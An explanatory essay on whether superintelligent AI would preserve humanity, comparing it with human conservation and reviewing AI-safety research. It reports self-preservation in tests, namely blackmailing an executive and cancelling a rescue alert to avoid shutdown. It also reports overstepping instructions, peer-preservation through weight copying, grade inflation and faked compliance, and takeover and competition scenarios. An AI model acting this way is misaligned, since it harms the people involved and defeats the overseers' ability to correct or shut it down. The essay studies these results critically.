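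Cats and foxes brought by settlers once reduced the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, to about 300 animals. People controlled the predators and bred numbats in captivity, and there are now between 2,000 and 3,000, but they live in 0.04 per cent of their former range. A machine that liked people about as much as Australians like numbats might keep humans alive in a very small part of the world.

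Human affection can also endanger a species. After a video of the desert rain frog's squeak went viral, more people wanted one as a pet, and that demand has become another threat to the species. Affection also goes mostly to large or attractive animals. Few people raise money for freshwater molluscs, although 44 per cent of them are threatened.

Governments have agreed to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its seas by 2030. They have designated about 20 per cent of the land and 10 per cent of the ocean so far, but only 3.5 per cent of the ocean has effective protection, according to Infobae's *Proteger el 30% del planeta para 2030 es posible* (2026). Helen O'Neill and 35 other scientists put the land figure higher, at 26.8 per cent. Their estimate extrapolates from a tenth of the world's land and includes areas where, for example, rules that protect drinking water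 also happen to protect wildlife. The data are from 2022, and governments have not officially recognised all of these areas, according to Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras*.

*Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15 per cent of its output. It put farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage biodiversity at between $274 billion and $542 billion. People spend more on things that harm nature than on protecting it, usually without intending the harm.

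### Has wealth made people protect nature more?

Some economists expect damage to nature to rise as a country industrialises and then fall as it grows rich, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. People who have enough to eat are freer to care about whales, and they can buy substitutes for what they used to take from the wild. If this were a general rule, it would support the hope that machines with abundant resources would treat other species gently.

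Fossil fuels are the closest thing in human history to the sudden abundance that machines would find in space. They gave people far more energy than wood, muscle and wind had. Coal replaced firewood, which spared some forests. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, but hunters with engine-driven ships then killed far more whales than before, partly to make margarine. Since 1850, the total weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, while people and their animals have multiplied. People used the new energy to clear more land and catch more fish, so abundance did not lead them to leave wild animals alone.

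The recoveries since the 1970s are better evidence for the hopeful view. Greenspoon and colleagues, for example, find a moderate increase in marine mammals in recent decades. But it is hard to know how much wealth contributed to these recoveries. Brazil, Costa Rica and Colombia have greatly expanded their protected areas, though none of them is among the richest countries. Rich countries also move some of the damage abroad, since a country can let its own forests grow back while importing beef and timber from forests elsewhere. *International trade drives biodiversity threats in developing nations* (Lenzen et al., 2012) traces about 30 per cent of species threats to goods made for export.

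The evidence that wealth by itself makes societies protect nature is therefore weak. Wealth makes protection easier for people who already want it, but it also gives everybody else better tools for exploiting nature. Even if environmental damage falls once a society is rich enough, the fall comes too late for species that have already died out.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People have a selfish reason to protect nature that machines would lack. Freshwater mussels, for example, filter algae and bacteria out of rivers, and people need clean water. People have still failed to save many mussels, but they might have done even less without that reason. Machines that could do without clean water, crops and breathable air would need some other reason to protect living things.

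Human kindness to animals probably also grew out of feelings that evolved for living in families and groups. Machines would not have those feelings by default. But they learn from human writing, which contains much affection for animals as well as instructions for poisoning them. It would be surprising if this training had no effect, but nobody can predict the effect from how humans have treated whales.

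Much of the harm people do comes from millions of separate decisions. No one decided to melt the penguins' ice, and people who wanted to save it could not make others stop burning coal. A group of machines that could agree on a plan and keep to it might avoid such accidents, if it wanted to. It would also know what it was destroying, whereas people have wiped out species they had never heard of.

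The biggest difference between people and such machines is the share of their resources that protecting other species would take. Protecting 30 per cent of land and sea would cost between $100 billion and $180 billion a year, according to Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026). That is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces. To keep the whole Earth habitable, machines spread across space would probably have to give up about a billionth of their resources, a share a million times smaller. They could therefore care much less than people do and still protect life better. This is the best reason to think the human record is too pessimistic a guide.

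However, the advantage would come only after the machines had expanded. People mostly began protecting other species after they had done the damage. Whalers stopped when few whales were left to catch, and the oryx returned because a few had survived in captivity. People took thousands of years to fill the Earth, which gave some species time to adapt and later generations time to change their minds. An industry that doubled every year or every month would give its makers much less time.

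## How do today's AI systems weigh humans, animals and other AIs?

Researchers cannot test what a free superintelligence would do, but they can ask current models to choose between lives and watch what they do when a person or another AI is in danger. Stuart Russell thinks the results are alarming. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation and that "they believe their own existence is more important than that of human beings". He said people knew this from observation and to some extent from measurement, but he named no study. Several teams have measured something close to what he describes, with more mixed results than his statement suggests.

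### Turning choices into a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. One question offered a choice between saving an OpenAI model's weights from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The main set had 500 outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a devastating asteroid strike.

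To compare outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues had to turn these choices into numbers. They assumed that each outcome has a score for the model, and that the score varies somewhat from one question to the next. If outcome x has the average score μ(x) and the variance σ²(x), the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between the scores into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A computer then searches for the scores that best fit the choices the model actually made.

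This works only if the choices are consistent. If a model preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, the three could not be ranked on one scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle like this. Many models also tended to choose a particular letter when they had no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", so the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers.

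### Exchange rates between lives

To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved, N, and fitted a curve to each group's scores:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

Suppose a is 1 for both Japanese people and Americans, while b is 2.3 for Japanese people and 0 for Americans. Saving one Japanese person then scores 2.3. Saving ten Americans scores ln(10), which is also about 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten to one. The rate is very sensitive to the scores. If the gap in b were 1.8, the rate would be about six to one.

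GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. In a separate test about years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. This is the closest thing to the measurement Russell mentioned.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the answers depended on how they asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options, and placed the questions inside long records of software work. The scores stayed much the same. But a critic who used the published code to rerun the experiments about saving lives found that one change of wording mattered. Mazeika and colleagues had stated only who would be saved under each option, and the critic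 added that the other group would die.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original study | Critic's rerun, original wording | Critic's rerun, deaths stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The ranking of the groups stayed the same, but most of the difference between them disappeared. The critic suspected that models took the original question to be about which news they would prefer to hear, rather than whom to save. Mazeika replied that the original wording already implied a choice between the two groups. He also said that the rates came much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering. A participant in *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, a discussion of similar tests on newer models, quotes this remark and concludes that the whole effect disappears in models that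 reason. That goes further than Mazeika did, but an AI making real decisions about people's lives would probably reason first.

Another weakness of the finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is that the question called the model "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, the critic found that the model gave much more weight to healthy years for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant, and the least weight to healthy years for an AI assistant not called "you". The model may have been answering partly as if "you" were a person, as is nearly always the case in human writing.

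It is also uncertain whether a single scale can describe a model's judgements. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should accept the second item plus $20 in exchange for the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent for a single scale to reproduce. But the models were estimating other people's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about the models' own.

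### Do these preferences affect what models do?

A preference for some lives over others would matter much more if it changed a model's behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models for this effect. They first had each model choose between outcomes, including saving people of different religions and nationalities and animals of different species. The resulting preference scales predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for checking.

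The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures as entries in a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other AI models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promises. For comparison, the researchers also tried prompts that varied in other ways.

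| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranked highly | Promises an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models wrote better when urged to, so they had room to improve, but they did not try harder for the lives they had ranked highly. The last row suggests that they had taken in the promises, since they did worse work for harmful causes. A broad aversion to harm therefore affected their behaviour, but their finer rankings of lives apparently did not. The test covers only writing quality, though, and a model might still act on its rankings if it had to decide directly whom to help.

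Preferences about work seem to affect behaviour more. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models avoided tedious tasks and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they liked something resembling leisure. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, also found that models' stated preferences usually matched their choices in a virtual environment. The match was closer in some models than in others, and rewording the questions changed some answers.

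### Animals

*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), by Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues, introduced a test called AnimalHarmBench. It contains 1,850 questions taken from Reddit post titles and 2,500 made by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other AI models score each answer on whether it would make harm to animals more or less likely. The results differed considerably between models and between kinds of animal.

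*Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave models 1,003 statements that treat animals as mattering less because of their species, and asked whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. The statements covered 44 species, and more than half were about animals that people eat. The models were good at recognising speciesism but seldom condemned it. In longer answers, they often justified harm to farm animals but refused to justify harm to other animals. This is roughly what one would expect from systems trained on human writing, since many people eat some animals and keep others as pets.

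The study also compared models with human volunteers. In direct choices, the models were more likely than the volunteers to save one human rather than several animals. But their choices seemed to depend more on mental ability than on species. When a human and an animal had equal abilities, the models showed no preference, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the benchmark's statements, which reflect only attitudes common in Western, English-speaking countries. A model that calls a statement acceptable would also not necessarily harm an animal. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment came closer to testing behaviour and found that models did not work harder for the species they had ranked highly. Neither benchmark tests the case that matters most for wild animals, in which a machine plans to build a large project of its own where they live.

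### When a person stands in the way

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested a conflict between an AI and a person by giving 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

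In a further scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a dangerous temperature, and an automatic alert was about to summon help. The model could cancel the alert, although its instructions allowed this only for false alarms and drills. The executive intended to replace the model, and his plans for the company conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

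These results are hard to interpret because the scenarios are artificial. Anthropic itself called the server-room case extremely contrived. The models had few other ways to protect their goals, and the emails gave them obvious material for blackmail. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test. In a version with instructions to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. One might expect a model that was only playing a part to behave worse when it recognised the fiction, so this counts against role-play, the most reassuring explanation. But what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

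Anthropic attributed the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", as quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), but at the time it knew of no such case outside experiments. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI draw conclusions their evidence cannot support. They criticise vague concepts, results that depend on the details of the test, and a shortage of experiments that isolate causes. For example, the server-room scenario does not show how much a model values a human life in general. To find that out, researchers would have to vary what the model and the person each stood to lose, and see when the model's choice changed.

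Agents have since done serious harm that no one requested outside a staged scenario, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. However, they were apparently trying to get a better test score, and no one's life was at stake.

### Protecting other AIs

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models would protect one another. They told a model about its past dealings with another AI, then gave it a task that would lead to the other AI's shutdown. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other AI without being asked to.

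*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, tells the model to clear a server before shutting it down. The server holds another AI's weights, which the model can copy somewhere safe. In another scenario, the model has to grade the other AI's work, and the company will switch that AI off if the grade is low. The work deserves a low grade, so the researchers can see whether the model inflates the grade. Other scenarios test whether the model disables a shutdown setting, or obeys only when it believes somebody is watching.

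The rate of such behaviour reached 99 per cent in some cases. The models behaved this way most often towards AIs with a record of good cooperation, but also did so towards uncooperative ones. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when another AI was present.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the study with five of the models. It confirmed that models protect a cooperative AI more, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI under assessment with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low grade. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how often the models protected the AI and the person.

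This makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation. The models may have been imitating a colleague who covers for a friend, a story that is probably common in their training text. The comparison was also uneven, because the person would lose a job while the AI would be switched off. If models gave an AI's existence as much weight as a person's, one might expect them to work harder to save the AI than to save the person's job. But each condition had only 50 runs, so chance alone could move a rate near 50 per cent by about 14 points either way and hide a moderate difference.

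The replication did not establish why models protect others, but it found that Kimi K2.5 nearly always recognised in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions, and gave a justification. Claude models sometimes openly refused to take part because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal can also obstruct people who need to switch a system off, but they at least know what the model is doing.

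Models also favour themselves in less dramatic ways. In one experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the option aligned with themselves 65.6 per cent of the time. The researchers found that this bias depended on which model a system took itself to be. They compared it to human self-love but did not think it implied feelings or a human sense of self.

### Norms among machines

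If free machines lived mostly among other machines, their treatment of people might depend on the norms they developed together. Moltbook, a website like Reddit that opened in January 2026, offered a first look at this. AI agents post, comment and vote there while people mostly watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, for example in how activity and popularity were distributed.

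Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a society. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile comments led to more hostility in the same discussion, but agents usually withdrew from personal quarrels. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, found that agents' behaviour developed very differently from that of people living together. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the interaction may be a superficial imitation of how people behave online.

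Human instructions explain much of what happened. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the number of posts and comments and the amount of spam changed overnight when new instructions set firm limits, but that agents largely ignored gentler advice. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary hardly changed, so those probably came from the models themselves. The study also found that agents hardly ever argued. The objections reported in *MoltNet* are compatible with this if they were rare among millions of comments, but that would make them weaker evidence of a working system of norms.

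People could also intervene more directly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), an attempt to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A post threatening humanity might therefore have come from a person.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In 2025 Ashery and colleagues had pairs of AI agents play a naming game, in which both gained if they chose the same name and lost if they did not. Each agent saw only the results of its own earlier rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Barrie and Tornberg (2025) reply in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training. A remembered convention can still guide behaviour, much as people follow customs they did not invent. But only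 the agents had a stake in the outcome of these games, so the experiments don't indicate whether a group of machines would agree to protect people.

### Is Russell's claim right?

The evidence supports the first part of Russell's claim better than the second. Models from several developers have lied, blackmailed or disobeyed to avoid being shut down, at least in staged situations. This shows that they tend to preserve themselves under some conditions, though "instinct" suggests more consistent behavior than the experiments showed.

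There is much less evidence for the claim that AI systems consider their own existence more important than that of human beings. The answers about wellbeing come from a single 2024 model, GPT-4o, and may be partly due to the word "you". In the server-room scenario, models put their goals and survival ahead of a man's life, but he was about to replace them and the situation was highly artificial. In the replication of Potter's study, models protected a person's job about as often as another AI's existence. The evidence better supports a weaker claim than Russell's, that some models have sometimes put themselves first in tests. That is worrying enough, because companies are giving these systems more and more work.

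### Would any of this last in a superintelligence?

If a superintelligence kept something like the values in these tests, people would probably survive. Even in its most troubling answers, GPT-4o gave an American life about a tenth of the weight of a Japanese one. A machine with abundant resources could spare humanity by giving up about a billionth of them, so even a heavily biased concern for human life would be more than enough, as long as it affected the machine's actions. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to doubt that this concern would affect them.

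There is some reason to expect values from human writing to persist. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models were more alike, probably because developers train them on much the same text. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This fits the theory that capable agents protect their goals, although the models only answered questions and did not resist any change.

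Developers can change these preferences quite easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The same method could presumably remove a model's concern for people. A free system that trained its own successors might weaken that concern by accident if it rewarded them only for building factories faster.

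Training can also change the form a tendency takes without removing it. The replication of Potter's study tested OLMo-3-7B at three stages of its later training. The rates of four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3 per cent at the first stage and 15.1 per cent at the last. But the rate of copying the other AI's weights to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. If the study had measured only the copying, the training would have looked successful. The study tested one small model, but developers could make the same mistake with a larger one.

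An AI's values might also stay the same but have different consequences once machines are more intelligent than humans. Present models usually put humans ahead of animals, and the study of speciesism tentatively suggests that they do so because humans are more intelligent. If so, a superintelligence that kept the same principle would put itself and other machines ahead of us. It might then treat people as well as we treat dogs or as badly as we treat pigs, and human writing contains plenty of support for either.

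## What changes if many machines compete?

A machine might keep some concern for people through every redesign and still be outcompeted by a rival that had none. Schmidhuber expects many free AIs with many goals, so the fate of life on Earth may depend more on which of them grow fastest than on what goals most of them have.

There might not be many machines to compete. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber thought it likely that within a few decades an AI could go from human level to vastly superhuman in hours or days. A reader objected that the first AI to do this might take over before it had any rivals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) instead expects many competing AIs, because AIs have so far improved gradually in many places at once, and armies, companies and private users all want different ones.

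### How selection works

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AIs much as it shaped animals. He borrows three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which mentions genes:

1. AIs differ. One has the rule "don't break the law", and another has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law".
2. New AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate whatever already works.
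3. Some kinds of AI leave more copies than others. The AI that will break the law when nobody is looking has more options, so it sometimes earns more, and its owner can afford to run more copies of it.

When these steps repeat, even a small advantage builds up. Suppose one AI in 1,000 is careless about harming bystanders, and careless AIs leave 110 copies for every 100 that careful ones leave. The careless AIs will be half the population after 73 generations and 99 per cent after 121. Reaching half will take 73 years if a generation lasts a year, or about ten weeks if it lasts a day.

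Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help an AI spread at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother will then mate again sooner, and this requires no malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build cleverer AIs that nobody can understand, because this reduces human control.

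Schmidhuber remarks that the survivors will define which values are good, since only survivors promote their values. He may well be right as a prediction, but this offers people little comfort, because the survivors could be machines that value only growth. Hendrycks thinks that Schmidhuber and others who welcome such a future confuse evolution with progress. Competition can harm even the competitors, by leading them to waste resources on arms races and exploit whoever is generous. He also expects that if AIs could edit their own values, some would make their own spread their only goal, and would then outcompete AIs that cared about anything else.

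However, selection is weak when the advantage is tiny. The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If taking that light let an AI leave more copies of itself by the same fraction each generation, AIs that took it would need about ten billion generations to grow from half the population to 99 per cent. At one generation a year, that is longer than the Sun will last. Selection is therefore a poor reason to expect a mature civilisation in space to seize the Earth's sunlight. It is much more dangerous in the early years, when an AI that ignored people's need for land and cool air might grow several per cent faster than one that respected it.

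### Who does the choosing?

One reply to Hendrycks is that people decide which AIs to copy. Breeders made dogs out of wolves by keeping the tame ones, and developers can go further, because they can retrain a model that behaves badly. An equation by the geneticist George Price, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's reasoning beyond biology, has room for both processes:

change in the average of z = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] ÷ w̄.

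Here z is the trait (1 for a careless AI and 0 for a careful one), w is the number of copies an AI leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive if careless AIs leave more copies. Δz is the average difference in z between an AI and its copies, so the second term, E(wΔz), covers any changes designers make.

Suppose half of the AIs are careless and again leave 110 copies for every 100 left by careful ones. Selection alone raises their share from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. If developers correct one in ten careless copies each generation, the share instead falls to 47.1 per cent and keeps falling. If they correct only one in twenty, careless AIs that start out rare will still spread until they make up 45 per cent of the population. Developers can therefore counteract selection, but only if they remove the trait faster than competition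 spreads it.

Hendrycks doubts that they will. Developers are competing too, and they can correct only the faults they notice. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute on the road. A test that weeds out visibly careless AIs may similarly leave the ones that hide their carelessness, a problem dog breeders didn't have because puppies don't pretend to be tame.

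Once machines are free, they, rather than human developers, would design their successors, and they would have reasons to pass on their own goals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a minimal regard for humanity could last indefinitely if AIs were competent and coordinated enough to prevent unwanted changes in their descendants' values. Without coordination, a group that kept its values while its rivals gave up theirs for faster growth would own a shrinking share of resources. A small share might still be enough to look after the Earth, provided rivals could not take that share away.

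### The price of waiting in a race

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems. He explains in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs at war might need to grow quickly, or to seize what people live on, to win. A delay of a couple of days makes almost no difference to a whole civilisation, but one competitor can lose a large share of the final resources because of it.

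Two competing groups of machines might have industries of equal size that double every month. They are racing to claim a fixed stock of resources, such as the metal and sunlight of the solar system, and each will end up with a share proportional to its size. If one group stops growing for a month to protect the Earth, its rival becomes and remains twice as large. The careful group then gets a third of the resources instead of half, losing a third of what it could have had.

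The two groups together lose almost nothing. They finish claiming the resources less than two weeks late, because the rival takes most of what the careful group leaves.

If D is the delay and T is the time an industry takes to double, the careful group's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(D/T)).

| Delay to protect the Earth | Industry doubles every week | Every month | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 45% | 49% | 49.9% |
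| 1 month | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| 1 year | Almost nothing | 0.02% | 33% |

If ten equal groups doubled every month, and one waited a month while the others kept growing, that group would end up with 5.3 per cent of the total instead of 10. If all ten waited, each would still get 10 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A machine willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for human survival would not accept losing a third or a half of them, so all ten groups might destroy a living Earth that they would prefer to keep.

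The real division could be more even than in this example if a treaty fixed everybody's share in advance. It could also be much less even, because the larger side might take everything in a war. And if one side's space probes left a month after its rival's and travelled at the same speed, the rival's would reach every galaxy first.

Soares replied that he did not particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive lead and cut such a conflict short. If Soares is right, people would avoid a long war between machines, but their fate would depend entirely on the winner's goals.

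People have also killed bystanders in this way. In 1942 the British authorities in Bengal removed boats and rice from the coast so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. Nobody involved regarded the villagers as the enemy, but a famine the next year killed at least two million people. Historians dispute how much the policy contributed to it.

#### One fast group is enough

People might not be safe even when most machines do not want to expand. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that a fast industrial expansion would happen if only some AIs wanted it, unless the AIs reached an agreement or the others fought to stop it.

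Suppose there are 100 equal groups and 99 of them are content to stay the same size. If the remaining group doubles every month, it will outgrow the other 99 combined in less than seven months. To stop it, the others would have to notice and act while it was still small. If they fought it on Earth, the war could harm people as much as the factories would have.

Greenblatt also expects mass death to be more likely during the struggle for power if more AIs escape. With more of them, there is a greater chance that at least one would gain from starting a pandemic.

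### Losing influence without a fight

Competition could push people aside even if no machine attacked anybody. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this possibility in 2025 as gradual disempowerment. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect it to happen in three parts of society:

- *The economy.* AIs replace workers and then managers, until companies need people neither to do the work nor to decide what work to do.
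- *Culture.* AIs produce more and more of what people read and watch, and some of it exploits human weaknesses.
- *The state.* AIs run the administration efficiently, but citizens have no effective way to take part in governing.

Competition can reduce human influence even when no company wants that. If one insurance company employs people to check every decision its AI makes and another does not, the second can charge less. Customers move to it, and the first has to drop the checks or close. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future in this way even if every AI faithfully did what its operators wanted.

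*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people working without AI would probably compete at first with teams of people and AI assistants, rather than with machines working alone. Such a team might win because it is faster, even though its output reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI. Important work could therefore gradually stop reflecting what people care about while people were still officially doing it.

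*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that lives on AI revenue with a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. But those citizens have little say in government, so the examples are better evidence that people would lose power than that they would become poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place first.

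The paper proposes that governments introduce a tax on AI while they still have a reason to. The tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It would raise money for people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make governments depend on AI for their income. Citizens would need a firm legal right to the proceeds before they lost the power to demand one.

#### What the critics say

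*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and shares. If AIs earned no wages either, all income would go to the humans who own capital. AIs could invest it for them with superhuman skill, as long as misaligned AIs didn't sabotage this.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose its income. However, the essay accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much, and everybody else would depend on those owners or on the state. The owners would depend on courts and police to protect their property, and by then these might consist mostly of machines.

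Jedlička's objection is political. In the scenarios of gradual decline that he examines, each harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts them. He thinks real societies would notice what was happening, quarrel over it and organise. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He predicts that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and he calls this upheaval a *social singularity*.

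OpenAI's decisions to pause some of its training in 2026, after its agents misbehaved, are a small example of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing. But resistance works best while people can withhold something that others need. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a tax revolt hurts a government that depends on income tax. Jedlička is therefore most convincing about the early years. If the decline were slow enough, people might not organise until they had nothing left to bargain with.

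Gradual disempowerment would not kill anybody by itself. People without influence might live comfortably for a long time on savings or public payments, but they could not stop the machine economy if it began expanding onto farmland or heating the atmosphere.

### When rivals protect bystanders

Hendrycks thinks a large group of AIs may be the best defence against a selfish one. He calls this an "AI Leviathan", after the state that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people needed to keep the peace. He also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups learned to band together against anyone who tried to dominate them, helped by weapons that let a weak person defeat a strong one.

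Hendrycks sees two main problems. First, the strongest AI might overpower all the others, since power is often that concentrated. Second, AIs that cooperate well might cooperate against people. He notes that humans help one another because they can expect something in return, but seldom cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AIs can work together against an outsider, although they all came from one developer and were not rivals. Hendrycks concludes that a Leviathan would have to keep depending on people, but he expects competition to reduce that dependence, since AIs could do things more efficiently without people.

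Rivalry might give AIs a reason to treat people well for a while. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep human allies more easily during a transitional period if it killed fewer people. Small countries have often gained when two great powers competed for their support. This protection would end once human help no longer affected who won.

A group of machines that cared about people could protect them for longer. If there are ten groups, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of caring, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. That group could give the others something in return for leaving the Earth alone, and if they were not in a race, it would not have to give much.

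If each of ten groups of machines has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, and those chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is. Having many machines makes it more likely that one group will protect people, but also that another will expand recklessly. The outcome then depends on whether the protective group can restrain the reckless one or make a deal with it. The chances are probably not independent, though, because developers train their models on much the same text. All ten groups might therefore care about people, or none might.

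#### Could machines agree to slow down?

Rivals sometimes spare a place that none of them cares about. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases there and puts territorial claims on hold. Each country only had to prefer an empty continent to one that its rivals controlled. Competing machines might agree to leave the Earth neutral for the same reason, but this would be much easier once they had moved their industry into space. The Earth would at first hold all their factories, whereas Antarctica held little that countries needed in 1959.

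*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a reason for AIs to slow down earlier. The first AIs that could do research without human help would face the same problem as their makers, because a superintelligence built in a hurry might not share the AIs' goals either. Influential groups of AIs might therefore enforce a pause, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to build a superintelligence safely. A reader of the essay thought this unlikely. The reader saw no reason to expect AIs to be attached to their present values, as people may be, and predicted that any capable AI would want faster progress.

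Machines might be better than people at keeping such an agreement. They could agree to use only programs simple enough for their rivals to check, or jointly build a machine whose only job was to enforce the rules. Secret copies would be hard to find, but a secret industry would be easier because large factories give off heat that rivals could detect from space.

The table gives the likely result for people under different conditions.

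| Conditions among the machines | Likely result for people |
|---|---|
| One machine outgrows all the others combined | Its goals decide whether people survive |
| Equal rivals race on Earth and cannot trust one another | War, heat or loss of farmland kills many people or everyone, even if most machines care slightly |
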